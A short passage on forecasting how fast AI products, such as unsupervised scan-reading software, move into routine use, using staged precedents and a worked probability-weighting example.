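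A more useful reply is to divide deployment into stages. A program that reads scans without a doctor may be unlike any earlier program, but hospitals have bought new technology before, insurers have decided whether to cover it, and legislatures have changed laws for it. Forecasters can use those precedents for the stages that people still control, and use recent AI products to estimate the rest. They can also check whether AI is shortening its own deployment. If it is, each new generation of tools should move from release to routine use faster than the last in the same kind of organisation.

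A forecaster who remains unsure can give weight to both views. Suppose that an AI product has a 5% chance of wide use within five years if it behaves like past technologies, and a 70% chance if AI really does remove most of the obstacles. Someone who thinks the second view has a 20% chance of being right should say

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 18%

Most of that 18% comes from the less likely view. So two people who agree on every past lead time can still disagree widely about AI if they give different weight to the possibility that the past is a poor guide.
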